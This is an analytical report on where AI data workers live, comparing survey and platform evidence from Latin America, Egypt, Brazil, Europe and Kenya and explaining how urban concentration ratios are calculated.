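# The geography of AI data work: why remote workers gather in large cities, and how crowd work spread beyond the Global North

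## What AI data work is and how researchers find out where it is done

AI data work is paid work in which people produce, label or check data for artificial intelligence systems, or do the systems' tasks when they fail. It includes recording a sentence for a voice assistant, outlining pedestrians in street photographs and correcting a machine's transcript. This work became established in the second half of the 2000s, and some of the best-known advances in AI depended on it. One example is ImageNet, the picture database that in 2012 showed how powerful deep learning could be. More than 50,000 people labelled its 14 million images by hand, according to *Where does AI come from?*, a study of data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela by Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025).

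Apart from language, little in these tasks ties them to a place. Someone in a village with a laptop and a steady connection could do most of them as well as someone in the capital, and would probably pay less rent. Yet surveys mostly find the workers in cities. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025), for instance, reports that workers there lived mainly in Cairo and Alexandria. Any explanation of this pattern depends on what counts as data work and how researchers find out where the workers live.

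### What data workers do

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) provides the usual classification of AI data work. The researchers interviewed and surveyed platform workers in France and found that they served AI in three ways.

Preparation means making or labelling the data a system learns from. In one task, workers drew circles round the tomatoes and carrots in photographs of salads. One worker guessed that the pictures would train a nutrition app, but another, an unemployed 25-year-old living in the countryside, never found out what the task was for.

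Verification means checking a system's output after the system's release. For example, one transcriber spent six months listening to recordings a few seconds long, comparing them with a voice assistant's transcripts, and correcting the mistakes.

In impersonation, people do work that customers believe a machine is doing. Some French shops bought cameras that were supposed to spot shoplifters automatically and alert the guards. Tubaro and colleagues found that people on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, were watching the footage and spotting the shoplifters.

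The scheme began with platforms, but *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) also applied it to outsourcing firms, because the tasks there are much the same, though in different proportions. Online marketplaces carry mostly preparation, while buyers tend to send confidential work, such as verification and impersonation, to firms they can supervise. A researcher who looks only at marketplaces will therefore see very little of this confidential work.

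### Crowd work, online freelancing and labelling centres

Workers reach these tasks through several arrangements, which the literature often runs together.

Crowd work, also called microwork, consists of small tasks that a platform offers to a large pool of registered workers, usually for a fixed payment per task. Any qualified worker can replace any other, and the client does not choose a particular person. Amazon Mechanical Turk made the model famous, and its competitors include Microworkers and Clickworker. Much of crowd work is data work, though the same platforms also sell services such as "likes" for social media pages.

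Online freelancing also runs through platforms, but one client hires one identified worker for a whole project, such as a website or a logo. The two can negotiate, and the pay is better. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates by the United Nations' International Labour Organization of $7.60 an hour for freelancers on platforms and $3.30 for data workers.

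A labelling centre is an office that a firm or contractor rents and equips with computers. Its employees do data work there, often for a foreign client and often alongside older outsourcing services such as telephone support.

The different ways of organizing data work overlap. Freelancing platforms list some cheap data entry, and crowd-work platforms occasionally offer translation. Clickworker and Appen, which began as self-service marketplaces, now also recruit, train and supervise teams for particular clients. In Madagascar, workers with good reputations on international platforms win tasks there and pass them on to relatives and friends, in living rooms and cybercafés. Tubaro and colleagues also met a French worker who checked a voice assistant for an American company. A Chinese platform had taken the order and posted the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor recruited the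 workers, and a contractor in Italy managed the day-to-day work.

The distinctions between these arrangements matter because the evidence on location does not cover them equally. The most detailed geographic records come from online freelancing. Braesemann, Lehdonvirta and Kässi (2020), in *ICTs and the urban-rural divide*, mapped this work across more than 3,000 US counties, but they note in a footnote that their data exclude microwork. Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues (2021), in *The global polarisation of remote work*, mapped 1.8 million jobs in 139 countries from one large platform, whose listings range from data entry to management consulting. These jobs surely include some data work, along with a great deal of other work.

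It is unclear whether findings about freelancers apply to crowd workers. A web developer competes on a skill that takes years of training, and big cities have more places to train. A crowd worker circling tomatoes needs no such training. Freelancing may well be more concentrated in large cities than crowd work is, but the freelancing records alone cannot show whether this is true.

### Measuring concentration

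Most data workers may live in cities simply because most people do. To find out whether cities have more than their share of data workers, researchers have to account for population, which they commonly do in one of two ways.

Participation per head is the number of workers, or of completed jobs, in a place divided by its population. The concentration ratio is a place's share of the country's data workers divided by its share of the country's population. A ratio above 1 means that the place has more than its share. Take an invented country of 10 million people with 1,000 data workers, half of them in the capital:

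| | Population | Data workers | Workers per 100,000 people | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 million | 500 | 25 | 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5 |
| Rest of country | 8 million | 500 | 6.25 | 50% ÷ 80% = 0.625 |
| Whole country | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

The concentration ratio is also the local participation rate divided by the national one, and 25 ÷ 10 gives the same 2.5. Dividing the capital's rate by the rate in the rest of the country instead gives 25 ÷ 6.25, or 4. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees them in different studies could easily think the studies disagree. The concentration ratio also has a maximum that depends on a place's share of the population. A city with a fifth of the population cannot have a ratio above 5, even if every data worker in the country lives there, so ratios for places of very different size are hard to compare.

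In the American county study, the result depends on the measure. Metropolitan counties supplied most of the online freelancing in absolute numbers, but rural counties supplied more per head on average, even though only 21% of them supplied any. Worldwide, Braesemann and colleagues found that capital regions won more jobs per head than other regions. On average, capital regions won more than three times as many per head in the OECD countries plus Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa, and more than 15 times as many in the countries the study classed as the Global South. That Global South group excludes India and Brazil, which matters when comparing the figure with other studies.

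### What counts as urban

Those results differ partly because of the geographic units used. The county study used the US government's classification, which assigns each county to a type of area. A metropolitan area has an urban core of at least 50,000 people, a micropolitan area has a core of at least 10,000, and everything else is rural. Because the classification depends on the core rather than the county's total population, a thinly settled county can be metropolitan if it belongs to a larger agglomeration, and a county with well over 10,000 inhabitants can be rural if they live far apart.

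The worldwide study compared regions that contain the national capital with regions that don't. This is different from comparing urban and rural areas, since São Paulo, for example, is grouped with the Amazon as non-capital.

In 2020, the UN Statistical Commission endorsed a standard method for comparisons between countries, the Degree of Urbanisation. It ignores administrative borders and divides land into one-kilometre squares. According to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a city is a cluster of adjoining squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 50,000 people in all. Towns and semi-dense areas have at least 300 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 5,000 people in all. All other areas are rural. National definitions use various other criteria, including administrative status and the main local occupation.

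The share of people counted as urban depends heavily on the definition used. According to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), 58% of the world's population is urban under national definitions. Under the Degree of Urbanisation, the figure is 81%, with 45% living in cities and 36% in towns. The gap is widest in Central and Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where governments class many dense settlements as rural. These regions include several important suppliers of data work.

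If those world figures described a single country, and 90% of its data workers said in a survey that they lived in urban areas, the concentration ratio would be about 1.55 if the population is counted as 58% urban and 1.11 if it is counted as 81% urban. Most of the urban overrepresentation disappears with the higher figure. Rural people, the other 10% of the workers, would have about a quarter of their proportional share on the first count and about half on the second.

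The example also shows a weakness of asking workers to describe where they live. People use "town" and "village" differently, so a worker's answer may not match the census category. If the survey did not collect addresses, researchers cannot reclassify the workers under another definition, and the numerator and denominator will rest on different definitions of "urban".

### The sources and their biases

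Platform transaction records list completed jobs, with dates, prices and the worker's location. They are detailed because they don't rely on anyone to remember or volunteer information. But they count jobs, not people, so one busy freelancer can outweigh twenty occasional ones. They are also sparse at the local level. Braesemann, Lehdonvirta and Kässi had 34,198 American projects from six months of 2013, an average of about 11 per county, and more than half of the counties had none. Braesemann and colleagues collected what one platform's programming interface let them retrieve, and say they don't know how much of the whole market their sample covers. They argue that serious sampling error is unlikely because the pattern is steady from year to year, though this is less reassuring about other platforms than about the one they studied.

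The recorded location may also be wrong. Some Venezuelans use virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, to pose as residents of neighbouring countries and get better tasks. *Ghostcrafting AI* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) describes identity masking as one of the tactics used by platform workers in Bangladesh. When one person wins tasks and shares them among cousins, the record shows only one account at one address.

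Researchers can survey crowd workers directly by posting a questionnaire on the platform as a paid task. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, gathered 1,675 responses in Spanish-speaking countries and 477 in Brazil this way, using questionnaires with more than 100 questions. Researchers can ask about schooling, children, other jobs and home towns, none of which appears in a list of transactions. Using the same questions on the same platform in several countries also makes the answers comparable.

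However, the only people who answer are those who use that platform, see the task before the places run out and think the fee is worth their time. Workers with slow connections or frequent power cuts are probably less likely to answer, which would over-represent well-connected places in the sample. The results also depend on when the survey is run. In 2022, the Latin American team sent a second questionnaire to earlier respondents and found high turnover. It concluded that pandemic restrictions had pushed people towards data work the year before.

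Web traffic is a rougher measure. Estimates of visits to a platform's website by country can show where interest is rising or falling, without the platform's cooperation. But visitors include clients and curious people as well as workers, virtual private networks can make visits appear to come from the wrong country, and national totals don't show whether visitors are in a village or the capital.

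Fieldwork finds data work that online methods miss. In Madagascar, home internet is so expensive that relatively few people work through platforms on their own. Most of the data work that Casilli and colleagues found there took place in the offices of small companies, which supply the computers and the connection. A questionnaire posted on Microworkers would have reached a handful of Malagasy respondents and missed the main part of the industry. The researchers instead went to the firms, interviewed workers and managers in person, and observed work at four companies, all in the capital, Antananarivo. These observations can't show whether similar offices exist in provincial towns, which only visits to those towns could establish.

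### Why no survey is representative

Researchers have neither a list of all data workers nor reliable totals from which to draw a representative sample. Platforms publish numbers of registered accounts, but many accounts are inactive and many people hold several. The often-cited figure of 163 million online workers worldwide counts registrations and includes freelancers as well as data workers. Employees of labelling centres may not be registered on any platform, and relatives who help at home are not recorded anywhere. Tubaro and colleagues conclude in their Latin American study that the idea of statistical representativeness hardly applies, since nobody knows the boundaries of platform populations.

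Researchers who suspect that a survey has missed rural data workers cannot correct it by the usual method of weighting, because there is no census of data workers. A pollster who reaches too few older voters, by contrast, can use the census to decide how much extra weight to give each of them. A larger sample from the same platform does not help either, because it only measures that platform's users more precisely.

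Surveys of workers are also limited in explaining why data workers gather in cities, because they leave out everyone who never became one, and online surveys cannot reach people who are offline. If poor connections keep thousands of villagers out of data work, a survey of workers will not include them. The few rural respondents will be people who have a usable connection, and their answers may give the impression that rural internet is adequate. To learn whether connectivity, schooling or something else keeps people out, researchers have to compare workers with the general population of the same places, or track how participation changes when a place's internet connections change.

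## How urban data workers are in the countries studied

Researchers have asked data workers in many countries about their pay, schooling and families, but far fewer have published where those workers live. The published locations are in different units: two named cities for Egypt, a breakdown by state for Brazil, and a simple urban-rural split for Latin America as a whole.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed people who work through online platforms in 21 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, and found that 93% of them lived in urban areas. It published the results in 2025 as *Survey on workers in web-based digital platforms*. *Mujeres en la economía de plataformas* (2026), a study of women in platform work, describes in more detail how the ILO ran the survey. SEGIB, the secretariat of the Ibero-American summits, produced that study with the ILO and UN Women.

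Two surveys focus on Brazil. Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2023), in *Microwork in Brazil*, surveyed 477 users of the platform Microworkers. Tubaro and colleagues later compared these respondents with Argentines and Venezuelans. Bridi and Zanoni (2024), in *Digital microwork platforms in Brazil*, reached 99 crowd workers through social media groups and LinkedIn.

For *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Miceli, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues collected 577 questionnaires covering nine European countries, including France. The newest and smallest survey is Kenyan. WageIndicator, a foundation that compares wages across countries, carried it out with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, and published preliminary results in *Life After Meta* (2026).

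| Place and source | Survey dates | Respondents | Recruitment | Where they live | Urban share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Raymond and colleagues) | May–September 2024 | 639 | Paid tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker | Mostly Cairo and Alexandria, with others from all over the country; no percentages | 43% |
| Brazil (Viana Braz and colleagues) | January 2023 | 477 | Paid task on Microworkers | 51% in the states of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais | 87% |
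| Brazil (Bridi and Zanoni) | 2022 dataset | 99 | Social media groups and LinkedIn | 74 cities in 21 of the 27 states | 87% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (ILO) | December 2023–March 2024 | 1,153 | Questionnaire on eight freelancing and microtask platforms | 93% urban | About 81% |
| Argentina (Tubaro and colleagues) | 2020–22 | 220 | Paid tasks on Microworkers, later Clickworker | Not among the characteristics tabulated | – |
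| Venezuela (Tubaro and colleagues) | 2020–22 | 214 | As in Argentina | Not among the characteristics tabulated | – |
| Nine European countries (Miceli and colleagues) | March 2023–April 2024 | 577 | Online platforms | Country only, in the summary of results | – |
| Kenya (WageIndicator) | 2026 | 57 | Through the Data Labelers Association | Not in the preliminary results | – |

The last column uses national definitions of "urban" and has an entry only where there is some survey data on residence to compare it with. The Egyptian share comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *International Data* tables, and the Brazilian share from the 2022 census. The regional share is the UN's estimate for 2018, and the actual share will have risen slightly since.

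### The 93% in Latin America

About 81% of the region's population is urban, so the 93% urban share of the sample is less striking than it sounds. The concentration ratio for urban people is 93 ÷ 81, or 1.15. It could have been at most 1.23, if every respondent had lived in a town or city.

Rural people made up 7% of the sample but about 19% of the population, a ratio of 0.37. About 80 of the 1,153 respondents were rural, whereas a proportional sample would have had about 220. Dividing the urban ratio of 1.15 by 0.37 gives 3.1, so a person in a town or city was about three times as likely to be in the sample as a person in the countryside. Because four in five people in the region are already urban, even a severe shortage of rural workers raises the urban ratio only slightly.

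The regional average is not quite the right yardstick, though, because the sample does not resemble the region. According to SEGIB, 34.5% of respondents lived in Brazil, 19.3% in Chile and 16.6% in Mexico. Chile has only about 3% of the region's people, and it is one of the more urban countries. Guatemala, Honduras and other countries with large rural populations had to share what little Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and Venezuela left over. Weighting each country's urban share by its part of the sample, with older UN figures, raises the yardstick from 81% to roughly 85%. That takes a good deal off the rural shortfall:

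| If 93% of respondents are urban and the population is ... | Urban ratio | Rural ratio | Urban ratio ÷ rural ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% urban (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 1.15 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| 85% urban (the region, weighted to match the sample) | 1.09 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| 43% urban (Egypt, as an invented example) | 2.16 | 0.12 | 18 |

The definition of "urban" matters less here than elsewhere, because UN DESA found that national definitions in Latin America and the Caribbean agree fairly well with the Degree of Urbanisation, the standard method that ignores administrative borders. Where the two differ in the Americas, the Degree of Urbanisation tends to give a slightly lower urban share, which would raise the urban ratio slightly.

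Uneven response is a bigger worry. If rural platform workers were between a third and a half as likely as urban ones to find and complete the questionnaire, that would account for the entire rural shortfall. Such a difference would be large, but not absurd for a questionnaire that people could only find and answer online. SEGIB advises readers to treat the results as a case study of the people who answered.

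The survey also covers much more than data work. The ILO placed its questionnaire on freelancing marketplaces such as Workana and Upwork as well as on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Microworkers. The 93% figure therefore combines respondents whose work ranged from programming and graphic design to tagging data. Freelancers may well be the more urban group, since worldwide freelancing records show them strongly concentrated in capital regions. If half the sample were freelancers and 96% of those were urban, then 90% of the other half would be urban. For that other half, the urban ratio would fall only slightly, from 1.15 to 1.11, but the rural ratio would rise by more than 40%, from 0.37 to 0.53.

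"Urban" also includes small cities and towns. UN DESA counts about 12,000 cities in the world, not including towns, and 81% of them have fewer than 250,000 inhabitants. A respondent in a provincial town of 30,000 would normally be part of the ILO's 93%, just like one in the middle of Mexico City. So the ILO's result is evidence that few platform workers live in the countryside, but it doesn't show whether the rest are concentrated in the biggest cities.

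### Cairo and Alexandria

In their Egyptian survey, Raymond and colleagues name the large cities where most respondents lived, but don't give the share who lived in urban areas or the percentage in each city.

The ratio can still be roughly bounded. The governorates of Cairo and Alexandria hold about a seventh of Egypt's population, so if "mostly" means that more than half of the respondents lived there, the concentration ratio was at least 3.5. But many people who would say they live in Cairo actually live in Giza or another neighbouring governorate. The whole Cairo conurbation and Alexandria together hold closer to a quarter of the population, which would make the ratio at least 2. "Mostly" might also mean only that these were the two most common places, since the researchers add that the sample was well distributed across the regions. The ratio would then have no lower bound. The most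 likely reading is probably that the two cities' share of respondents was at least twice their share of the population.

Egypt also shows how much the meaning of the same survey result can differ between countries. Officially, 43% of Egyptians are urban. If 93% of the Egyptian respondents had lived in urban areas, a hypothetical figure taken from Latin America, the ratio of respondent share to population share would have been 2.16 for urban areas and 0.12 for rural areas. An urban Egyptian would then have been about 18 times as likely as a rural one to appear in the survey, compared with two or three times as likely in Latin America.

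But much of that contrast would come from how Egypt defines urban areas. Egyptian statistics classify places by administrative status, so a densely populated village in the Nile delta can have tens of thousands of inhabitants and still count as rural. UN DESA found that countries relying on administrative boundaries count considerably fewer people as urban than they would under the Degree of Urbanisation. If Egypt were 80% urban by that method, for example, the invented 93% for the same workers would give an urban ratio of 1.16 and a rural ratio of 0.35, almost exactly the Latin American result.

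The finding about Cairo and Alexandria does not depend on how "urban" is defined, because both are large cities under any definition. But the way participants were recruited could distort it. The researchers posted a 133-question survey in Arabic as a paid task. Microworkers took almost four months to supply 347 complete responses, while Clickworker supplied 292 in 16 days, about six times as many per day. When places fill that quickly, people who are online for much of the day have an obvious advantage. In addition to the 639 people who finished, 308 started but gave up, about a third of everyone who began. The survey took half an hour, so some of them surely lost patience. If dropped connections and power cuts accounted for many of the others, the completed questionnaires will include too few people from badly connected places. A simple test would be to compare the home regions of those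 who finished and those who gave up, at least for people who had stated a region before they stopped.

### Three Brazilian cities, or three states

Tubaro and colleagues write that slightly over half of their 477 Brazilian respondents live in cities such as Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Belo Horizonte. The three cities proper hold just under 10% of Brazil's population, according to the 2022 census. If those three cities alone accounted for half of the respondents, their share of respondents would be about five times their share of the population.

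The earlier report on the same respondents suggests a simpler explanation. Viana Braz and colleagues counted respondents by state, with 28.8% in São Paulo, 12.6% in Rio de Janeiro and 9.7% in Minas Gerais, whose capital is Belo Horizonte. These add up to 51.1%, which is also "slightly over half". The report names the three cities in a separate passage, as examples of places where a single person's living costs exceed $1,038 a month. The later article combines the living costs and the respondents in one sentence, so the half it places in the cities is most likely the half who lived anywhere in the three states, including the countryside.

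About 40% of Brazilians live in the three states, so their joint concentration ratio is 51.1 ÷ 40, or about 1.3, rather than 5.

The figures for each state are more informative than the total:

| State | Share of respondents | Share of Brazil's population | Concentration ratio | Share of the state living in its capital's metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 12.6% | 7.9% | 1.6 | About 75% |
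| São Paulo | 28.8% | 21.9% | 1.3 | Just under 50% |
| Minas Gerais | 9.7% | 10.1% | 0.96 | About 25% |

Population figures are from the 2022 census. Among the three states, the ratio is higher where a larger share of people live around the capital, as one would expect if data workers gather in big metropolitan areas. Three states are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in many other ways. Still, about 60 respondents lived in Rio, compared with about 38 in a proportional sample, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

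Counts of respondents by state cannot confirm Viana Braz and colleagues' conclusion that microwork has become a cultural phenomenon among urban adults. The total for São Paulo state, for example, does not separate respondents in sugar-cane country from those in the largest city in South America. The conclusion may still be true, and most microworkers are probably urban, since 87% of Brazil's population is.

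The other Brazilian survey gives a different impression. Bridi and Zanoni found their 99 crowd workers in 74 cities, and take this as a sign that the work has spread into the interior, beyond the state capitals and other large centres. Their data partly support this. Respondents came from 21 states, so at most 21 of the cities can be state capitals. The other cities, at least 53 of them, each had at least one respondent, so more than half of the sample lived outside the capitals. Some of these cities may be suburbs, however. Guarulhos, for example, would count as a city outside the capitals, though it borders São Paulo and has well over a million inhabitants. "City" is also a loose term here, because every Brazilian municipality has a town as its seat, even if that town is small and surrounded by farmland.

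The South was over-represented in this survey. It supplied 31% of respondents but has less than 15% of the population, a ratio of about 2. The Southeast, which contains the three states above, supplied 45% of respondents and has 42% of the population. Bridi and Zanoni work in Curitiba, one of the South's largest cities, and they approached people individually after an initial conversation. People are perhaps more likely to accept an invitation from a university they know. The South may really have more crowd workers per head, but this sample is weak evidence for it.

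Bridi and Zanoni sought workers from as many kinds of platform as possible, including little-known ones. Such a search finds scattered individuals more readily than a task posted on one busy website. The two Brazilian surveys reached different people. In the Microworkers sample, 61% were married or living with a partner and 53% had children at home, while 71% of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents were single and 78% had no children. If the recruitment method can change the family circumstances of the typical respondent this much, it can easily change where that respondent lives too.

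Bridi and Zanoni found that 52% of respondents said the platform decides where they do the work. They connect this with a rule on some platforms requiring workers to live in Brazil so that they can judge Brazilian language and culture. Such a rule limits which country people can live in, but they can still choose between a city and a village.

### Countries without residence figures

For Argentina and Venezuela, Tubaro and colleagues used the same questionnaire as in Brazil and tabulated age, sex, education, employment and earnings, but not place of residence. The Brazilian pattern of residence may not hold there, because data workers in the three countries differ in who they are and why they do the work. Women were 64% of the Brazilian respondents but only 30% of the Argentines and 36% of the Venezuelans. University graduates were 63% of the Venezuelans and little more than 40% in the other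 two countries.

For Europe, the published summary divides respondents only by country, and the countries are unevenly represented. A third of the 577 respondents were in Portugal, which has less than 4% of the population of the nine countries surveyed, so its concentration ratio is about 9. Italy supplied 20% of respondents, almost exactly in line with its population. Miceli and colleagues note that smaller European countries have more microworkers per head than larger ones. This may partly explain Portugal's share, but where the recruitment platforms were popular probably matters at least as much. Any urban share calculated from the pooled European sample would therefore mainly describe Portugal, Italy and Spain, and would be a poor guide to France or Germany. The earlier French study interviewed a rural data worker, so they do exist in France, but one interview cannot show how common they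 are.

The Kenyan survey had only 57 respondents, too few to divide by place. They were recruited through a workers' association during a wave of redundancies, after Meta ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi company that employed people to moderate content and train AI. More than 1,000 workers lost their jobs. The association met many workers who planned to leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves there. Some meant to return to their home countries, so they had come to Nairobi from abroad and had relied on this work to stay.

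This differs from the urban concentration in the platform surveys. An employee of a labelling centre has to live within reach of the office, unlike someone who does tasks on Microworkers, so a survey of such employees would mostly show where firms have their offices.

### Comparing one country with another

At least about 80% of the ILO survey's Brazilian respondents were urban. About 400 respondents lived in Brazil, and only about 80 people in the whole sample were rural, so this holds even if all 80 were Brazilian. The separate figure of about half for Brazil is the share of respondents who lived in three states, and those in the other 24 may well live in towns and cities too. It therefore doesn't show that Brazilian data workers are less urban than those in Latin America as a whole (93%) or Egypt ("mostly").

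Comparisons within a single country's survey are safer than comparisons between countries. Everyone in the sample of Viana Braz and colleagues used the same platform and answered the same questionnaire in the same month. If Microworkers is more popular in Brazil than in Argentina, that doesn't affect a comparison of Rio de Janeiro with Minas Gerais. The main remaining risk is that the platform, or the habit of answering its surveys, is more common in the better-connected state. The same risk applies when comparing Cairo and Alexandria with the rest of Egypt.

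Urban ratios can be compared between countries only if those countries define "urban" in roughly the same way. Definitions are roughly consistent within Latin America but not across continents. According to UN DESA, 161 countries and areas use administrative status in their definitions, and 78 of them use nothing else, while 117 use population size or density. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the official urban population is often little more than the population of what the UN method calls cities, so urban ratios there would be too high, as in the Egyptian example.

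The Degree of Urbanisation avoids this problem, but its figures contain other errors. Where a census publishes totals only for large districts, statisticians have to distribute the population across the map according to the buildings visible in satellite images. UN DESA concedes that this can merge separate towns into one enormous city, as seems to have happened around Hajipur in India. Láng-Ritter and colleagues argued in 2025 that such maps also systematically undercount rural people, after comparing the mapped population of areas later flooded by dams with the number of people known to have lived there. UN DESA rejects this because the maps deliberately place nobody on land that is now under water, so a shortfall there is not evidence of one in the rest of the countryside. If the critics were right, the rural population would be larger than the maps show, and data workers would be even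 scarcer in the countryside relative to population.

The surveys report residence so differently that better denominators would not help much. The Egyptian, Brazilian, Argentine and Venezuelan studies are the best available basis for comparing countries because they come from the same research programme, DiPLab, and share similar questionnaires and at least one platform. If the researchers have each respondent's municipality, they could use the UN method to classify every respondent as living in a city, town or rural area, and publish the three totals for each country. Readers could then see whether crowd workers on the same platform are more concentrated in Egypt than in Brazil, which they cannot tell from the published figures, although the bias towards people with good connections would remain.

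## The view that cities simply have more working-age people with usable internet

The simplest explanation for why data workers gather in large cities is that these cities have a higher proportion of working-age people and better internet. Raymond and colleagues offer this explanation in their Egyptian report, whose respondents lived mostly in Cairo and Alexandria. They write that, in practice, the work follows population and income, and that poorer rural regions often have fewer people in their prime working years and weaker connections.

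The argument has three premises:

1. To do data work, a person must be of working age and have a good enough internet connection.
2. A larger proportion of people meet both conditions in cities than in the countryside.
3. People who meet both conditions are equally likely to do data work wherever they live.

If all three are true, cities will have more than their share of data workers, and researchers need not look for any other cause.

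Raymond and colleagues state the first two premises but not the third, which the conclusion requires. They are also more cautious than this version of the argument, writing only that age and internet "favor" the concentration. They do not test the mechanism, and their report gives no figures on age or internet access by region. One of the two works it cites for the international pattern is the American county study, which found that rural counties supplied more online freelancing per head.

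*Urbanisation and the political demography of African cities* (Dorward and Hoelscher, 2026), which is about voting and protest, distinguishes compositional from contextual effects. In a compositional effect, similar people behave similarly everywhere, and places differ only because different people live in them. In a contextual effect, the place itself changes what people do. The Egyptian argument is purely compositional, so it implies that a 25-year-old with a good connection is as likely to take up data work in a Delta village as in Cairo.

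### What age and internet access could explain

The numbers in this example are invented. Of every 100 people in a country, 40 live in the city and 60 in the countryside. In the city, 65% are of working age and 80% have usable internet. In the countryside, the figures are 55% and 40%.

| Group | City | Countryside | City's share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Working age | 26 | 33 | 44% |
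| Usable internet | 32 | 24 | 57% |
| Both | 20.8 | 13.2 | 61% |

The city has 40% of the people and 61% of those who could do data work. The age gap adds about 4 percentage points to the city's share, and the internet gap adds about 17. A city resident is 1.18 times as likely as a villager to be of working age (65 ÷ 55) and twice as likely to have usable internet (80 ÷ 40). Together, these differences make a city resident 2.36 times as likely to be able to do data work (1.18 × 2).

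If a survey found that 61% of the country's data workers lived in the city, age and internet access would be enough to explain that share. Any higher share would need another cause. At 75%, for example, working-age people with usable internet would have to be about 1.9 times as likely to do data work in the city as in the countryside.

The calculation assumes that working-age people are no more likely to be online than children and pensioners, which is probably wrong. If 60% of working-age villagers had usable internet and the city's figure stayed at 80%, the city's share of eligible people would fall from 61% to 51%. Internet figures for whole populations or households can therefore make connectivity seem to explain more than it does.

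In the Latin American survey of platform workers, urban people were 2.3 to 3.1 times as likely as rural people to appear in the sample. For differences in working age and internet access to explain this, urban people would need to be about 2 to 2.6 times as likely to have usable internet, even if the age gap were as wide as in the invented example.

### Age in Egyptian towns and villages

CAPMAS, Egypt's state statistics agency, recorded the ages of 120,240 people for its 2021 Egypt Family Health Survey. The first three rows below are sums of the survey's five-year age groups, and the last row combines its figures on men's and women's schooling.

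| Group | Share of urban people | Share of rural people | Urban areas' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–64 | 62.1% | 57.3% | 44% |
| Aged 15–34 | 29.9% | 29.7% | 42% |
| Aged 35–64 | 32.2% | 27.6% | 46% |
| More than secondary schooling (of those aged 6 and over) | 24.7% | 12.0% | 61% |

Urban areas held 42% of everyone in the survey and 44% of working-age people, so the age premise is true for the working-age population as a whole, but it accounts for only two percentage points. According to Zawya's *Insights into Egypt's Labor Market Dynamics*, 13.6 million of Egypt's 31.1 million workers and jobseekers were urban in late 2023, also 44%.

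The gap disappears among people under 35. Nearly all of the urban advantage comes from people aged 35 to 64, and it exists because villages have more children. In Egypt, 38% of rural people were under 15, compared with 31% of urban people. A high birth rate lowers a village's working-age share without reducing its number of potential data workers.

Most data workers are young. Among the Egyptian respondents, 74% were under 35 (34% were aged 18 to 24 and 40% were aged 25 to 34). Tubaro and colleagues found similar proportions in Argentina and Brazil (71% each) and Venezuela (68%). People under 35 make up about half of Egypt's working-age population, so they were roughly three times as likely as older adults to be in the sample. This may be because younger people answer online surveys more readily. It is not because Egypt has an unusually large generation of young adults, since the country's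 "youth bulge" had reached the ages of 35 to 39 by 2023, according to the Economic Research Forum's *The Evolution of Labor Supply in Egypt through 2023* (2024).

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of age alone. Suppose that three-quarters of data workers are under 35, and that people of the same age are equally likely to do the work whether they live in towns or villages. Urban areas would then have about 43% of Egypt's data workers, one percentage point more than their share of the population.

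Cairo and Alexandria could be younger than the average Egyptian town. Jedwab, Pereira and Roberts (2019), in *Cities of Workers, Children, or Seniors?*, found marked differences in age structure among the world's largest cities, and Dorward and Hoelscher found that the share of young people varied widely among 399 African cities, even within a country. But age structure alone is unlikely to explain the two cities' share of the Egyptian respondents, which was probably at least twice their share of the population. Even if a city had no children or pensioners, its share of Egypt's working-age people would be only 1.7 times its share of the population. For a city's share of Egyptians aged 15 to 34 to be twice its share of the population, 60% of its residents would have to be in that age group, compared with 30% nationally.

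### Young people who move to the city

Young adults in many countries leave the countryside to study or work, which is probably why the premise that cities have more working-age people sounds plausible. The European Commission notes that relatively few people in their twenties live in the European Union's predominantly rural regions. The OECD's *Rationale for creating cities for all ages* also reports that the largest cities in its member countries keep attracting younger people. Age may therefore explain more about where data workers live in Europe than in Egypt.

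Egypt has had little rural-to-urban migration. Its population doubled in 30 years while the urban share stayed the same, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Has international migration reduced internal migration in Egypt?* (2019), which describes internal migration as very low by world standards. *Internal Migration in Egypt* (2026), a briefing by the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies, reports that the 2017 census counted nearly 8.3 million internal migrants, about 8% of the population. It also reports that only 26% of migrants had moved from a rural to an urban area, while 13% had gone the other way. If those proportions apply to the census total, net rural-to-urban migration amounts to about 1% of the population.

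ECES reports net migration losses of 2.7% for Cairo and 0.3% for Alexandria, and net gains of 3.7% for Giza and 3.1% for Qalyubia, the two governorates next to Cairo. Much of this is probably people moving out to the suburbs, so Greater Cairo may still be gaining migrants. The rates also cover all ages, and a city can lose families while it gains people in their twenties. Still, they don't support the idea that young people moving from villages explain Cairo's concentration of data workers.

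Migration seems to have little effect on age structure in other countries too. In *The potential of internal migration to shape rural and urban populations*, Menashe-Oren and Bocquier used censuses from 45 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to calculate what the urban and rural populations would eventually look like if birth, death and migration rates never changed. They then repeated the calculation with no migration between the two. Although young adults moved far more than anyone else, the number of children and old people per working-age adult was almost the same both times. Moves in opposite directions largely cancelled out, and differences in birth rates had a much stronger effect.

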